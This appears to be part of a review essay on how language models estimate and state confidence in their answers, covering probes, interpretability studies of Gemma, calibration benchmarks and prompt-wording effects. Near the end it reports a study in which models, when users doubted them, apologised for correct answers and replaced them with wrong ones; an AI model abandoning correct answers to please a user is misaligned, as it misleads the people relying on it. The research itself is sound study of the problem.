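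In the same experiments, averaging the model's stated confidence and the agreement among its samples worked better than using either alone. In mathematics, the average reached 0.84 with two samples, while stated confidence reached 0.81 and agreement 0.79 with eight. If both were noisy estimates of the same quantity, taking more samples of either should have helped about as much as combining them, so they probably carry partly different information.

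### P(True) and P(IK) in newer models

Recent results for P(True) vary widely. Meyer and colleagues, who had no access to token probabilities, had the model write the probability as a number and got AUROCs of 0.920 and 0.959. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports only 0.51 to 0.61 for three models answering questions about tables. For one of them, a Gemini model, P(True) scored 0.507 while the confidence the model stated with its answer scored 0.812, so asking it to check its answer lost information it had already expressed.

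Results for P(True) vary partly because tests differ in which answers it must tell apart. The simulation by Xia and colleagues showed that a signal can have a high AUROC over a mixed set of questions just by tracking their difficulty. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) avoids this by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem. In 20 tests, the AUROC of P(True) ranged from 0.44 to 0.72 and was mostly below 0.6. The success of P(True) on trivia is therefore weak evidence that a model can check a particular piece of reasoning.

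Newer results on P(IK) largely confirm the old ones. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used a probe on the activations of six open models, leaving the models unchanged. They took the average activations after questions a model went on to get right, subtracted the average after questions it went on to get wrong, and scored each new question by how far its activations lay in the resulting direction.

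The probe, trained on trivia, transferred well to questions about which country a city is in (AUROC 0.73 to 0.88) and to simple sums (0.78 to 0.86). On the school maths problems, which had also been hard for the original P(IK), its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60. Some models answered "I don't know" unprompted, and the probe gave those questions especially low scores.

A prediction made before any reasoning may come too early for a problem that takes many steps. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that a probe could predict eventual success from the first few tokens of the reasoning, even among problems of similar difficulty. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe applied after 48 tokens reached an AUROC of 0.758 on 412 attempts in which the model had not yet stated an answer. That figure is uncertain because only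 45 of the attempts ended in a wrong answer, but it was still clearly better than the result from token probabilities alone.

### From a signal to a statement

These experiments show that language models contain information about whether their answers are right, but not that a model can put this information into words. The amount of information depends on the task and on how the model was trained. Researchers compute agreement by comparing separate runs, and a model has no access to the other runs during any one of them. P(IK) needs graded answers and an extra output, and its value never enters the model's text.

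Kadavath and colleagues tried a version of P(IK) in words, training the model to answer "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with a percentage. They hoped a few worked examples would help it handle new kinds of question, but early experiments showed no major gain, so they used the extra output instead.

Farquhar and colleagues concluded from the success of semantic entropy that models are better at knowing what they don't know than earlier work had suggested, but "they just don't know they know what they don't know". Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model tested in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), fits this description. It answered 57% of the questions correctly but stated the highest possible confidence for 98% of its answers. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance (0.5) at separating right answers from wrong ones. The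 entropy of its token probabilities in a single run reached 0.701 and a probe on its activations reached 0.805, but a user who sees only the text has access to neither.

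## How a stated confidence number is produced inside the model

When a model writes "95%", it picks the digits the same way as any other token, so something in its activations must have made "95" more probable than "60". In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), who all work at Google, looked for the cause in Google's post-trained model Gemma 3 27B.

This model passes each token through a stack of 62 layers. Within a layer, a mechanism called *attention* lets each token take in information from earlier tokens but not from later ones.

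The prompt contained a trivia question and the short answer the model had given earlier, followed by a line break and instructions to rate the answer with one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended with the word "Confidence" and a colon, after which the model wrote its label. The researchers converted the labels to numbers, so that "Highly likely" counted as 0.85, and later repeated the main experiments with ratings from 0 to 100.

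On the *just-in-time hypothesis*, the model works out its confidence at the final colon, by looking back at the question and the answer. On the *cached-retrieval hypothesis*, it evaluates the answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result in the activations at the line break, and retrieves it when it has to give a rating. At the line break the model has not yet received the rating instructions, so a confidence signal there cannot be a response to them. (The prompt does begin by telling the model that it will see one of its own earlier answers, which might already invite an evaluation.)

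### Steering, patching and swapping

The researchers steered the model with the difference between its activations on 25 answers it had rated "Almost certain" and on 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were right, so the difference could not simply reflect whether an answer was right. Adding it at the line break raised the model's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. At the token just after the line break, steering had no effect. The effect at the line break implies that the model had at least partly formed its confidence before the colon, since otherwise there would have been no confidence signal there to change.

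*Patching* means copying activations from one run of a model into another. The researchers first replaced the input for the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, and the model's ratings fell to the lowest label. They then restored the original activations at only one token in one layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. The line break therefore carries some of the information behind the confidence rating, but other tokens or layers must carry the rest.

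Kumaran and colleagues swapped activations between questions to test whether the line break stores confidence or only the answer, from which the model later works out its confidence. When they replaced the line-break activations of a question with a high confidence rating with those of a question with a low rating, the first question's rating fell. Swaps in the other direction raised ratings. Both effects were larger than those of swaps between questions with similar ratings, which disturb the network just as much. The question and answer in the prompt stayed the same, so the swap must have transferred something about confidence.

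### Blocking the route

Attention blocking stops one token from taking in information from another. When the researchers blocked the final colon from the question and answer, about 10% of the ratings changed, no more than when they blocked it from an irrelevant token. With a very short prompt, blocking the colon from the line break changed up to 21% of the ratings, mostly in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break from the answer changed about 20%, mostly in layers 22 to 28. Information about confidence seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then, in later layers, to the colon.

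With the original prompt, blocking the colon from attending to the line break had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information reached the colon indirectly, through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. That is plausible, but it weakens their claim to have ruled out just-in-time computation, because the model could have done some of the evaluation at those intermediate tokens, after the instructions had begun. The blocking results show only that the model does not evaluate the answer entirely at the final colon.

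A further test measured how much information passes through the line break. When every later token was blocked from accessing the last token of the answer, 50% of the ratings changed. When only the line break kept its access, 20% changed. The paper describes cached retrieval as the main route in the settings studied, not the only one.

The main results also held for maths and multiple-choice questions, and for Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, patching and swapping at the line break worked as before, but wiping out the signal there made no difference. The model had a second copy of the information about confidence, which had built up over the chain of thought and was about as strong at the chain's last token as at the line break.

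### More than a reading of token probability

Neuroscientists distinguish two accounts of confidence. In a *first-order* account, the signal that produces a decision also produces the confidence in it. In a *second-order* account, confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation of the decision. For example, someone who presses the wrong button and immediately notices the mistake must be using something other than the signal that moved their finger. (Philosophers use "second-order" differently, for claims about one's own beliefs.)

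On the first-order account, a language model's stated confidence would be a reading of its token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with six measures of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, including the average, the minimum and the first token's value. Together, these measures explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering or patching the token just before the answer, from which the model generates the answer's first word, had no effect on the ratings.

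The result is evidence against a simple first-order account, but all six measures concern the exact wording of the answer. The researchers did not measure the probability of the answer's meaning, added up over different wordings, which could explain some of the further 38%.

A richer evaluation is also not necessarily more accurate. Average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence. Stated confidence was not very stable either. When the model rated the same answers under two arrangements of the prompt, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.63.

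The evaluation can apparently begin earlier if the prompt lists the possible answers. In their study of abstention, Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions and examined its activations just before it answered. The activations explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in a confidence computed from the model's probabilities. Most of the variance they explained in each measure was independent of the other measure, so both seem to reflect only part of a richer internal state.

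Token probability and stated confidence can also diverge during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) compared them before and after follow-up messages in 24 combinations of model and question set. In all 24, after one type of message, the answer typically became more probable but stated confidence did not rise.

### Detecting an error

If a model evaluates its answers separately from producing them, it should sometimes detect errors in answers it has just given. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. The model classified 98% of its right answers as correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

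About 76% of the answers were right. The model says "no" much less often than "yes", but a "no" is much better evidence. It has a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.02 / 0.32, or 0.06, and lowers the chance that the answer is right from 76% to about 16%. A "yes" has a ratio of only 0.98 / 0.68, or 1.4, and raises the chance to 82%.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that a first-order system could never detect its own errors. The model always wrote the most probable token, so the signal that chose the answer would always rank it above the alternatives. This argument works for a choice between two options but not for open questions, where the most probable answer may have a probability of only 30%. A first-order system could use that low probability to mark its answer as probably wrong.

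Their data are more convincing. Among the wrong answers, token probability barely predicted which ones the model would reject, with an AUROC of 0.53. Stated confidence reached 0.70, and a probe on the line-break activations reached 0.96. The researchers recorded these activations before asking the model to check its answer, so its verdict was largely settled by then. However, the 0.96 measures how well the probe predicted the verdict, which was often wrong. Across all answers, the probe's output correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only at 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

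The model was better at rejecting wrong answers that it had not produced. On a subset of the questions, it accepted 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o, 11% of clearly wrong ones and 2% of answers from an unrelated subject. Its judgments therefore depend on how plausible an answer is, and its own mistakes are the most plausible to it, as Kadavath and colleagues also found.

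Patching showed that the line break also helps cause these verdicts. Corrupting the answer almost removed the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and restoring the line break alone recovered 74% of that ability. Erasing the line break alone did no harm, because the last token of the answer carries the same signal, but erasing both did more damage than erasing the answer token alone.

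When the model had a second try, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. When it changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right about a third of the time. Stated confidence did not predict which changes would succeed (AUROC 0.52), and the line-break activations predicted this only weakly (0.61). The model has a little information about which mistakes it can fix, but its stated confidence doesn't reflect it.

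### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026) report less favorable results in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They studied three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With one prompt, they asked a model to solve problems without mentioning confidence, and trained a probe to predict from its activations how often it would solve each problem in 50 attempts. With another, they asked it to rate its chances from 0 to 100 without solving the problem, and trained a second probe to predict the rating.

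Both probes worked in the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, the model for which Miao and Ungar report details. The accuracy probe explained 55% of the variance and the confidence probe 85%. Each probe is a list of weights, one per activation, that defines a direction. The *cosine* of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the accuracy and confidence probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that poorly calibrated ratings are "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

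They also steered the ratings by adding or subtracting a confidence direction. Adding it raised Mistral 7B's average rating on maths problems from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%. They found this direction using prompts that told the model how confident to be, one of which called it "extremely uncertain" about its mathematical abilities. They compared high and low ratings of the same problem, which rules out difficulty as an explanation. But the main difference between those ratings was the instruction, so the direction may partly represent compliance with it.

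In a further experiment, the researchers used the accuracy probe to set a target rating for each problem and then steered the model to it. Mistral's ECE fell from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points. The information is therefore present in the model, and researchers can make the rating follow it. But they trained the probe on the model's actual results and could have reported its output directly, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could use this information on its own.

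Miao and Ungar compared a prompt that asked the model only to rate its confidence with one that asked it to solve the problem as well. They computed one direction from high-confidence to low-confidence cases and another from high-accuracy to low-accuracy cases. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 with the rating-only prompt, but with the joint prompt it was negative in every layer and reached −0.63. They call this the "Reasoning Contamination Effect" and suggest that the model's effort on hard problems gets mistaken for confidence.

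The two extreme values come from different layers, 21 and 15, so the drop from +0.26 to −0.63 did not happen at any one place in the network. The name is also doubtful, because the model had not yet written any reasoning that could contaminate its rating. The joint prompt asked for the rating first and the solution second, and Miao and Ungar took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written either. The difference was that the model had a problem to solve next. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) starts from a similar hypothesis, that doing a task interferes with estimating one's confidence in it, and therefore asks models to estimate how many of ten questions they can answer before they attempt any.

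### Why directions at right angles can carry related quantities

Suppose two thermometers hang in the same room. One probe reads only the first and has weights (1, 0). Another reads only the second and has weights (0, 1). The two directions are at right angles and their cosine is 0, yet the probes give nearly the same reading every day. In general, if w and v are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how they vary together, then

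covariance of the two readings = wᵀ Σ v

The cosine depends on wᵀv, which leaves out Σ. A zero cosine is equivalent to zero correlation only in special cases, such as when all the activations vary equally and independently.

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode brain scans. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a decoder may give weight to a source that carries none of the relevant signal, because subtracting that source cancels noise. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* gives the formula for the usual remedy, which is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix. Unlike the raw weights, the result shows where the signal is.

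We would also expect a cosine near zero by default. Qwen 2.5 7B has 3,584 activations per token in each layer, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Two probes with a low cosine can also measure much the same thing. In the error-detection study, Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe to predict the model's verdicts on whether one sentence follows from another. It predicted the verdicts on trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.93, although its cosine with the trivia probe was only 0.13. Elsewhere in the paper, they treat a cosine of 0.007 between two other probes as confirmation that one signal is independent of the other, which has the same weakness as Miao and Ungar's argument.

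Miao and Ungar recognise the problem and ran further tests. They found ten directions that predict accuracy and ten that predict the rating. The accuracy directions explained at most 6% of the variance in the rating, and removing them left the rating almost as predictable as before. These tests are much better evidence than the cosine that accuracy and the rating are only weakly related in this model. They don't show complete independence, because the best-matched combinations of directions had correlations of up to 0.40.

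Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that a single direction in a model's activations governed how uncertain its wording sounded. This expressed uncertainty was only moderately correlated with how much the model's answers to the same question varied in meaning. The mismatch between the two predicted false answers better than the variation in meaning alone.

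### Circuits that raise confidence in wrong answers

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence when its answer is wrong. They had two post-trained models with 3 billion parameters answer a question and then rate their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. They measured the preference for high ratings by comparing the scores the model gave to high numbers, such as 90, with those it gave to low numbers, such as 10. They then replaced the wrong answer in the prompt with the right one, kept the cases where this sharply reduced this preference, and traced the connections responsible.

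Removing a *circuit* of 3,000 connections, out of more than half a million, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. In the Qwen model, eight of the ten most important components for one set of questions were also among the top ten for each of the other two sets.

The researchers then tried other replacements. For example, the model had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. They replaced "architect" with the right answer, "politician", the synonym "political leader", the wrong answer "priest" and the absurd "board game". Over all the cases, the four kinds of replacement reduced the preference for high numbers by similar amounts, between 7.7 and 8.7 points on the model's internal scale. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit raises confidence in whatever the model has answered, largely regardless of whether it is true.

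These results are also consistent with the model evaluating answers using false information. A model that takes Feilden for an architect should have little confidence in any of the four replacements. But a careful evaluation should put "board game" well below "priest", and the difference was small. The results also depend on which questions were selected. The researchers had set aside questions on which the right answer raised the model's confidence, and when they traced the connections for those, none of the ten most important components was the same. So the models do sometimes respond to a true answer, through other parts of the network.

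Weakening the circuit improved calibration, but too much weakening removed useful information. On one set of questions, moderate steering of the Llama model reduced the ECE from 0.570 to 0.063 and the Brier score from 0.495 to 0.146. Slightly stronger steering reduced the ECE further, to 0.020, but raised the Brier score to 0.161, because the ratings matched average accuracy better but became worse guides to individual answers.

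### Whether the findings conflict

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* treats the work of Kumaran and colleagues and that of Miao and Ungar as compatible evidence that the model has an internal signal that its stated confidence reflects poorly. This is broadly right, but the studies differ so much that they hardly test the same thing.

| | Models | Training | When the model gives its rating |
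|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | 27 billion parameters, with checks at 7 and 24 billion | Post-trained | After answering |
| Miao and Ungar | 7 to 8 billion | Base for the main comparison of directions | Before answering, or without answering |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3 billion, with a check at 7 billion | Post-trained | After answering |

Model size is unlikely to explain the difference, because Kumaran and colleagues found the same route in the post-trained version of Qwen 2.5 7B, and Miao and Ungar used the base version of that model. Timing is a more likely explanation. A model that rates its confidence before answering has no answer to evaluate and no line break after an answer in which to store the result, so it cannot use the route that Kumaran and colleagues traced. It has to judge from the question whether it is likely to succeed. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*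 (2026) also distinguishes knowing an answer from checking one already given. It tested the first and found that, before any special training, ten models' stated confidence was essentially uncorrelated with their accuracy.

Post-training may matter too, since a base model has had little practice at rating itself. Post-training could link the model's ratings to an evaluation of its answers, or merely teach it to sound confident. Miao and Ungar used a confidence direction taken from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to reduce the post-trained version's average rating from 88% to 11%. This shows that the direction still controls the rating after post-training, but not whether the rating depends on accuracy.

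The accounts disagree most clearly about how good the evaluation is. Kumaran and colleagues call it sophisticated, while Zhao and colleagues describe a mechanism that is largely insensitive to truth. Gemma's results support a position in between, because its verdicts distinguished plausible from absurd answers but it still approved two thirds of its own mistakes. To compare the accounts fairly, researchers would have to look for Miao and Ungar's two directions in a post-trained model after it has answered, at the line break where Kumaran and colleagues found the confidence signal.

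### What the route means for the two readings

Steering and swapping changed Gemma's ratings while the question and answer stayed the same, so an internal state helped cause the ratings. They therefore meet the causal part of the definition of a report. They also meet the causation condition that Šekrst's small models had not been shown to meet for claims about consciousness. Both conditions are met even if the evaluation is often wrong or a circuit pushes the rating too high. In those cases the rating is a poor report, but it is still a report if it is about the evaluation.

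The result also narrows down what that state could be. If "95% sure" describes token probability, Gemma's ratings are very poor reports of it, since the six measures explained only a tenth of the variance in the ratings. The ratings fit better with Evans's account of how people report their beliefs. On that account, the model considers whether the answer fits the question, and its rating expresses its judgment.

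The interventions might still have only made certain labels more likely. The error-detection study makes this less plausible, because restoring the same token also restored the model's yes-or-no verdicts, which use different words. In another study, steering changed whether the model declined to answer, although at a different point in the text. The evidence is limited because the ratings and the verdicts are both responses to questions about whether the answer is correct. A realist would also want the same signal to affect what the model does when nobody asks for an assessment.

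Deflationists such as Fenoglio can accept all of these experiments, because they hold that no activation could amount to a commitment. But the experiments do make it harder to defend the claim that a stated confidence only reflects how people write about a topic. They leave open whether a model has privileged access to its own knowledge, since another model that read the same question and answer might evaluate them just as well.

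## How well stated confidence tracks correctness

The experiments on Gemma show where a confidence rating comes from. A user who sees only the rating needs to know how often answers are correct at high ratings and at low ones.

Two early studies gave different impressions. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude to answer questions and state the probability that each answer was right. The stated probabilities were usually better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. Post-training tends to worsen the calibration of token probabilities, though, so they may have been a weak baseline. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, and were usually overconfident. Every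 way of asking worked poorly on questions that needed professional knowledge.

### Trivia questions

The best recent results come from an easy test, Meyer and colleagues' 99 trivia questions. Both models stated their answer and their confidence in the same reply, without examples or extra training.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 91% | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.956 |
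| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.937 |

These confidence levels are close to the true frequencies of correct answers, and much lower for wrong answers than for right ones. But DeepSeek made only nine mistakes and Sonnet eight. One more mistake, made with complete confidence, could have lowered DeepSeek's AUROC to 0.86.

Longer texts are harder to judge. The same researchers had DeepSeek write five checkable claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each claim, then compared the claims with Wikipedia. The articles supported 83 claims, contradicted five and did not settle the other 12. Average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones. The AUROC was 0.884, but one of the five contradicted claims had a confidence of at least 90%.

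Small models often state nearly the same confidence for every answer, as Gemma 3 4B did on trivia. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, its AUROC was also close to chance, at 0.535, so a "99%" from this model gives a listener almost no information about whether the answer is correct. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that more than 90% of ratings from post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters are near the maximum when the prompt simply asks for a percentage.

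### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the research organisation Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam lists each model's accuracy and, for most models, a calibration error based on stated confidence. This error is similar to the ECE, but it squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. A model that always said "100%" would have an error roughly equal to its share of wrong answers, which the last column gives for comparison.

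| Entry | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if it always said "100%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 54.8 | 39 | 45 |
| Second highest | 46.5 | 20 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 96 |

The second and third entries have almost the same accuracy, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51. Gemini's stated confidence was barely better calibrated than if it had said "100%" every time.

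The organisers' choice of questions makes models look more overconfident than they usually are. They accepted a question only if several leading models failed on it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and gets 100 wrong. On a test made up of those 100 questions, its confidence would be 90% and its accuracy zero. Later models weren't used to select the questions, but they probably share some weaknesses with the models that were. Errors in the answer key also make models look more overconfident. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong, and the organisers have since been revising the questions.

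Accuracy has also risen quickly. On HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions released in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80% right, GPT-6.2 Astra 72% and Gemini 4 Neon 71%. A model with 80% accuracy that gives 100% confidence for every answer has a calibration error of only about 20 percentage points. A newer model may therefore have a lower calibration error because it answers more questions correctly, even if it is no better at judging its answers.

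A model can also get a low calibration error by spreading its stated confidence across the scale. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared each model's stated confidence with random numbers between 0 and 100. OpenAI's o3 got 20% of the questions right, stated 55% confidence on average, and had an error of 34, far below the 83 of its predecessor, o1. Replacing o3's stated confidence with random numbers gave an error of 36, which was not significantly worse. The three other models they tested did worse than random numbers. o3 used the whole scale about evenly, but its accuracy hardly rose with its confidence.

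However, on GSM8K, an easy test of school maths problems, o3 was right 97% of the time and stated an average confidence of 84%. Its confidence therefore helped to distinguish this test from the hard one, but was of very little use for picking out the right answers within the hard one.

### Questions nobody could answer

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better picture of recent models because its questions vary more in difficulty. It tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. A quarter were about physical scenes, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter were calculations in which a small slip gives a plausible wrong answer, and another asked for particular words in well-known books. The last quarter asked for facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of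 a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than if it had stated 50% every time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Within each family, larger models scored better than smaller ones. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at its low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one, but did no better at the high one (0.121).

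ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the score as a measure of calibration, but the Brier score also rewards getting answers right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% right against the volunteer's 70.5%. We can allow for this by asking what each would have scored by stating their overall accuracy every time. Gemini would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143 and the volunteer 0.705 × 0.295 = 0.208. So Gemini's confidence ratings improved on that baseline by 28%, and the volunteer's by about half. On this measure the volunteer's ratings were considerably more informative, though one person is a very small sample.

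On the unknowable questions, the best models usually gave a confidence of 25% but picked the right option far more often than that. This may be because a person made up the wrong options and the choices contained clues. The 25% figure accurately reflected the models' lack of knowledge, but it was too low as an estimate of their chance of being right.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score on this test, but its stated confidence on *Humanity's Last Exam* was nearly always 100%. A single score for a model's self-knowledge would hide that difference.

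### Words on the tip of the tongue

People sometimes know that they know a word but can't produce it. In this *tip-of-the-tongue* state, they can often guess the first letter and usually recognise the word when they see it. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar state in language models and tested whether the models' statements revealed it.

One study used a set of 2,406 definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, each with a target word. The researchers removed proper names and definitions that gave away part of the word, and had a model paraphrase the rest so that no prompt matched a dictionary entry. Six open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, then tried to name each word 21 times. A model failed on a word only if none of its attempts produced an acceptable answer. The models failed on 15% to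 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones.

The models could still pick out most of these words from four options. Among failures with a clear result, recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11 to 1 in English and 5 to 1 in Chinese. This is weak evidence that the model has stored the word, because the definition alone may show which option fits. When the researchers removed the right word from the list, models still chose a plausible wrong one in 28% to 41% of cases.

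The main test therefore used no options. After a model failed, the researchers told it the word's first letter in English, or first character in Chinese, and let it try 20 more times. For comparison, they gave it 20 more tries without a hint, and also tested the effect of a wrong first letter or character.

| Share of failed words that the model then produced | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Another 20 tries, no hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
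| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The correct hint helped every model in both languages. For example, Qwen2.5 72B was asked to name the belief that a country should manage its international relations without consulting others. It answered "isolationism" 21 times. When told that the word began with *u*, it answered "unilateralism" in all 20 tries. It never gave that answer in 20 tries without the hint or in 20 with a wrong letter.

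The first-letter hint still added 50.5 percentage points on the English words that three people, checking the failures by hand, confirmed as the only good answer. The letter therefore seems to do more than show which of several fitting words the researchers wanted. But the model may be searching for any word that fits both the definition and the letter, rather than retrieving a stored word, and Xia, Zhang and colleagues can't rule this out. When they gave the first letter of a real but wrong word, models produced that word on 14% to 21% of the English items. The models produced the true target far more often, even among words that fitted the definition equally well, but this last comparison rests on 44 definitions and found no difference in Chinese.

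Which process is at work matters little to a user, because in either case the model could produce the word with a small hint. "I don't know that word" would therefore be an incomplete description of what it can do. The hint also worked on about half of the English words that the model had failed to recognise, so the two kinds of failure differ only in degree.

The models' statements did not reflect these differences. When models could reply that a word was on the tip of their tongue or that they didn't know it, the odds of a tip-of-the-tongue reply were 1.06 times as high for recognised words as for unrecognised ones. The uncertainty range was 0.75 to 1.50, so a modest relationship remains possible. How often a model gave this reply depended mostly on the model. In a wider check of 14 models on the 1,503 English words, Gemma 3 27B gave it four times and Mistral 7B 1,468 times, although the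 number of recognised failures varied only from 132 to 521.

Before each model tried to name a word, the researchers also asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it could pick the word out of four options. They compared this *feeling of knowing* with signals computed from the model.

| Signal | Available | AUROC for failed against successful naming |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | After one answer | 0.72–0.84 |
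| Entropy of the sampled answers | After 20 answers | 0.73–0.81 |
| Probe on activations | Before answering | 0.58–0.72 |
| Probability of "Yes" when asked if it would recognise the word | Before answering | 0.52–0.70 |
| Stated feeling of knowing | Before answering | 0.50–0.59 |

The last row shows the stated rating's best result, which came after the researchers told models to use the full scale and avoid round numbers. With the ordinary wording, the rating performed at chance. Even with the special instructions, a model used between 3 and 19 different values, while P(True) took hundreds of different values.

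The comparison puts the stated rating at a slight disadvantage, because the model was asked about recognising the word but scored on naming it. High ratings throughout would have been appropriate for a model that was likely to recognise nearly every word. But the rating also failed to predict which of the unnamed words the model would recognise (0.48 to 0.56). The probability of "Yes" on the same question was somewhat more predictive, so the stated number left out information that the model's output probabilities contained.

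Xia, Zhang and colleagues advise developers who want to know whether they can trust a name to rely on signals computed from the model, not on what the model says about itself. This is good advice for these 2024 models and for ratings given before an answer. The trivia results suggest it would be too pessimistic for a newer model that rates an answer it has already given.

### The wording of the request

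A model's stated confidence in the same answer can change when the question is reworded. Meyer and colleagues showed each model its original trivia answers and asked for its confidence in three equivalent ways: whether the answer was true, how probable it was on a scale from 0 to 100, and how probable it was that the answer was wrong. The second and third wordings changed the stated confidence by 4 to 8 points on average from the first. If a company sent every answer below 80% to a human checker, rewording alone would change whether 4% to 9% of the answers were checked. Neither alternative was better overall. One raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 but lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927.

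Calibration also depends on when the model is asked for its confidence. DeepSeek was well calibrated when it stated its confidence along with its answer, but when it was asked in a separate exchange afterwards, its average confidence fell to 78%, well below its accuracy of 91%.

Small additions to the prompt can have large effects on calibration. Han and colleagues asked o3 to explain its confidence as well as its answer. On the school maths problems, its calibration error dropped from 24 to 9 because ratings below 50% disappeared. The researchers had hoped to learn why o3 gave low ratings to easy problems, but it gave no explanation, even though its ratings changed. The other models' calibration stayed the same.

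Asking a model to rate a state may change that state. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared eight models' ratings of states such as interest and focus with probe readings of their activations before and after the question. Where the two were related at all, readings from before the question explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with 14% for readings from after it. An unrelated question about the length of the last reply shifted the probe readings just as much. Confidence may behave differently, since Kumaran and colleagues found a confidence signal in Gemma before the rating instructions began.

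### Contrary advice

Users often test a model's confidence by disagreeing with it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) questioned models' answers by saying they didn't think the answer was right and asking if the model was sure. The models often apologised for correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones.

Disagreement should lower a model's confidence, and for a question with two options we can calculate by how much. Suppose a model is 80% sure, so its odds are 4 to 1, and an independent adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The odds become 4 × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 1.7 to 1, a probability of 63%. If the adviser agrees, they become 4 × (0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 9.3 to 1, or 90%. The model should keep its answer in both cases.

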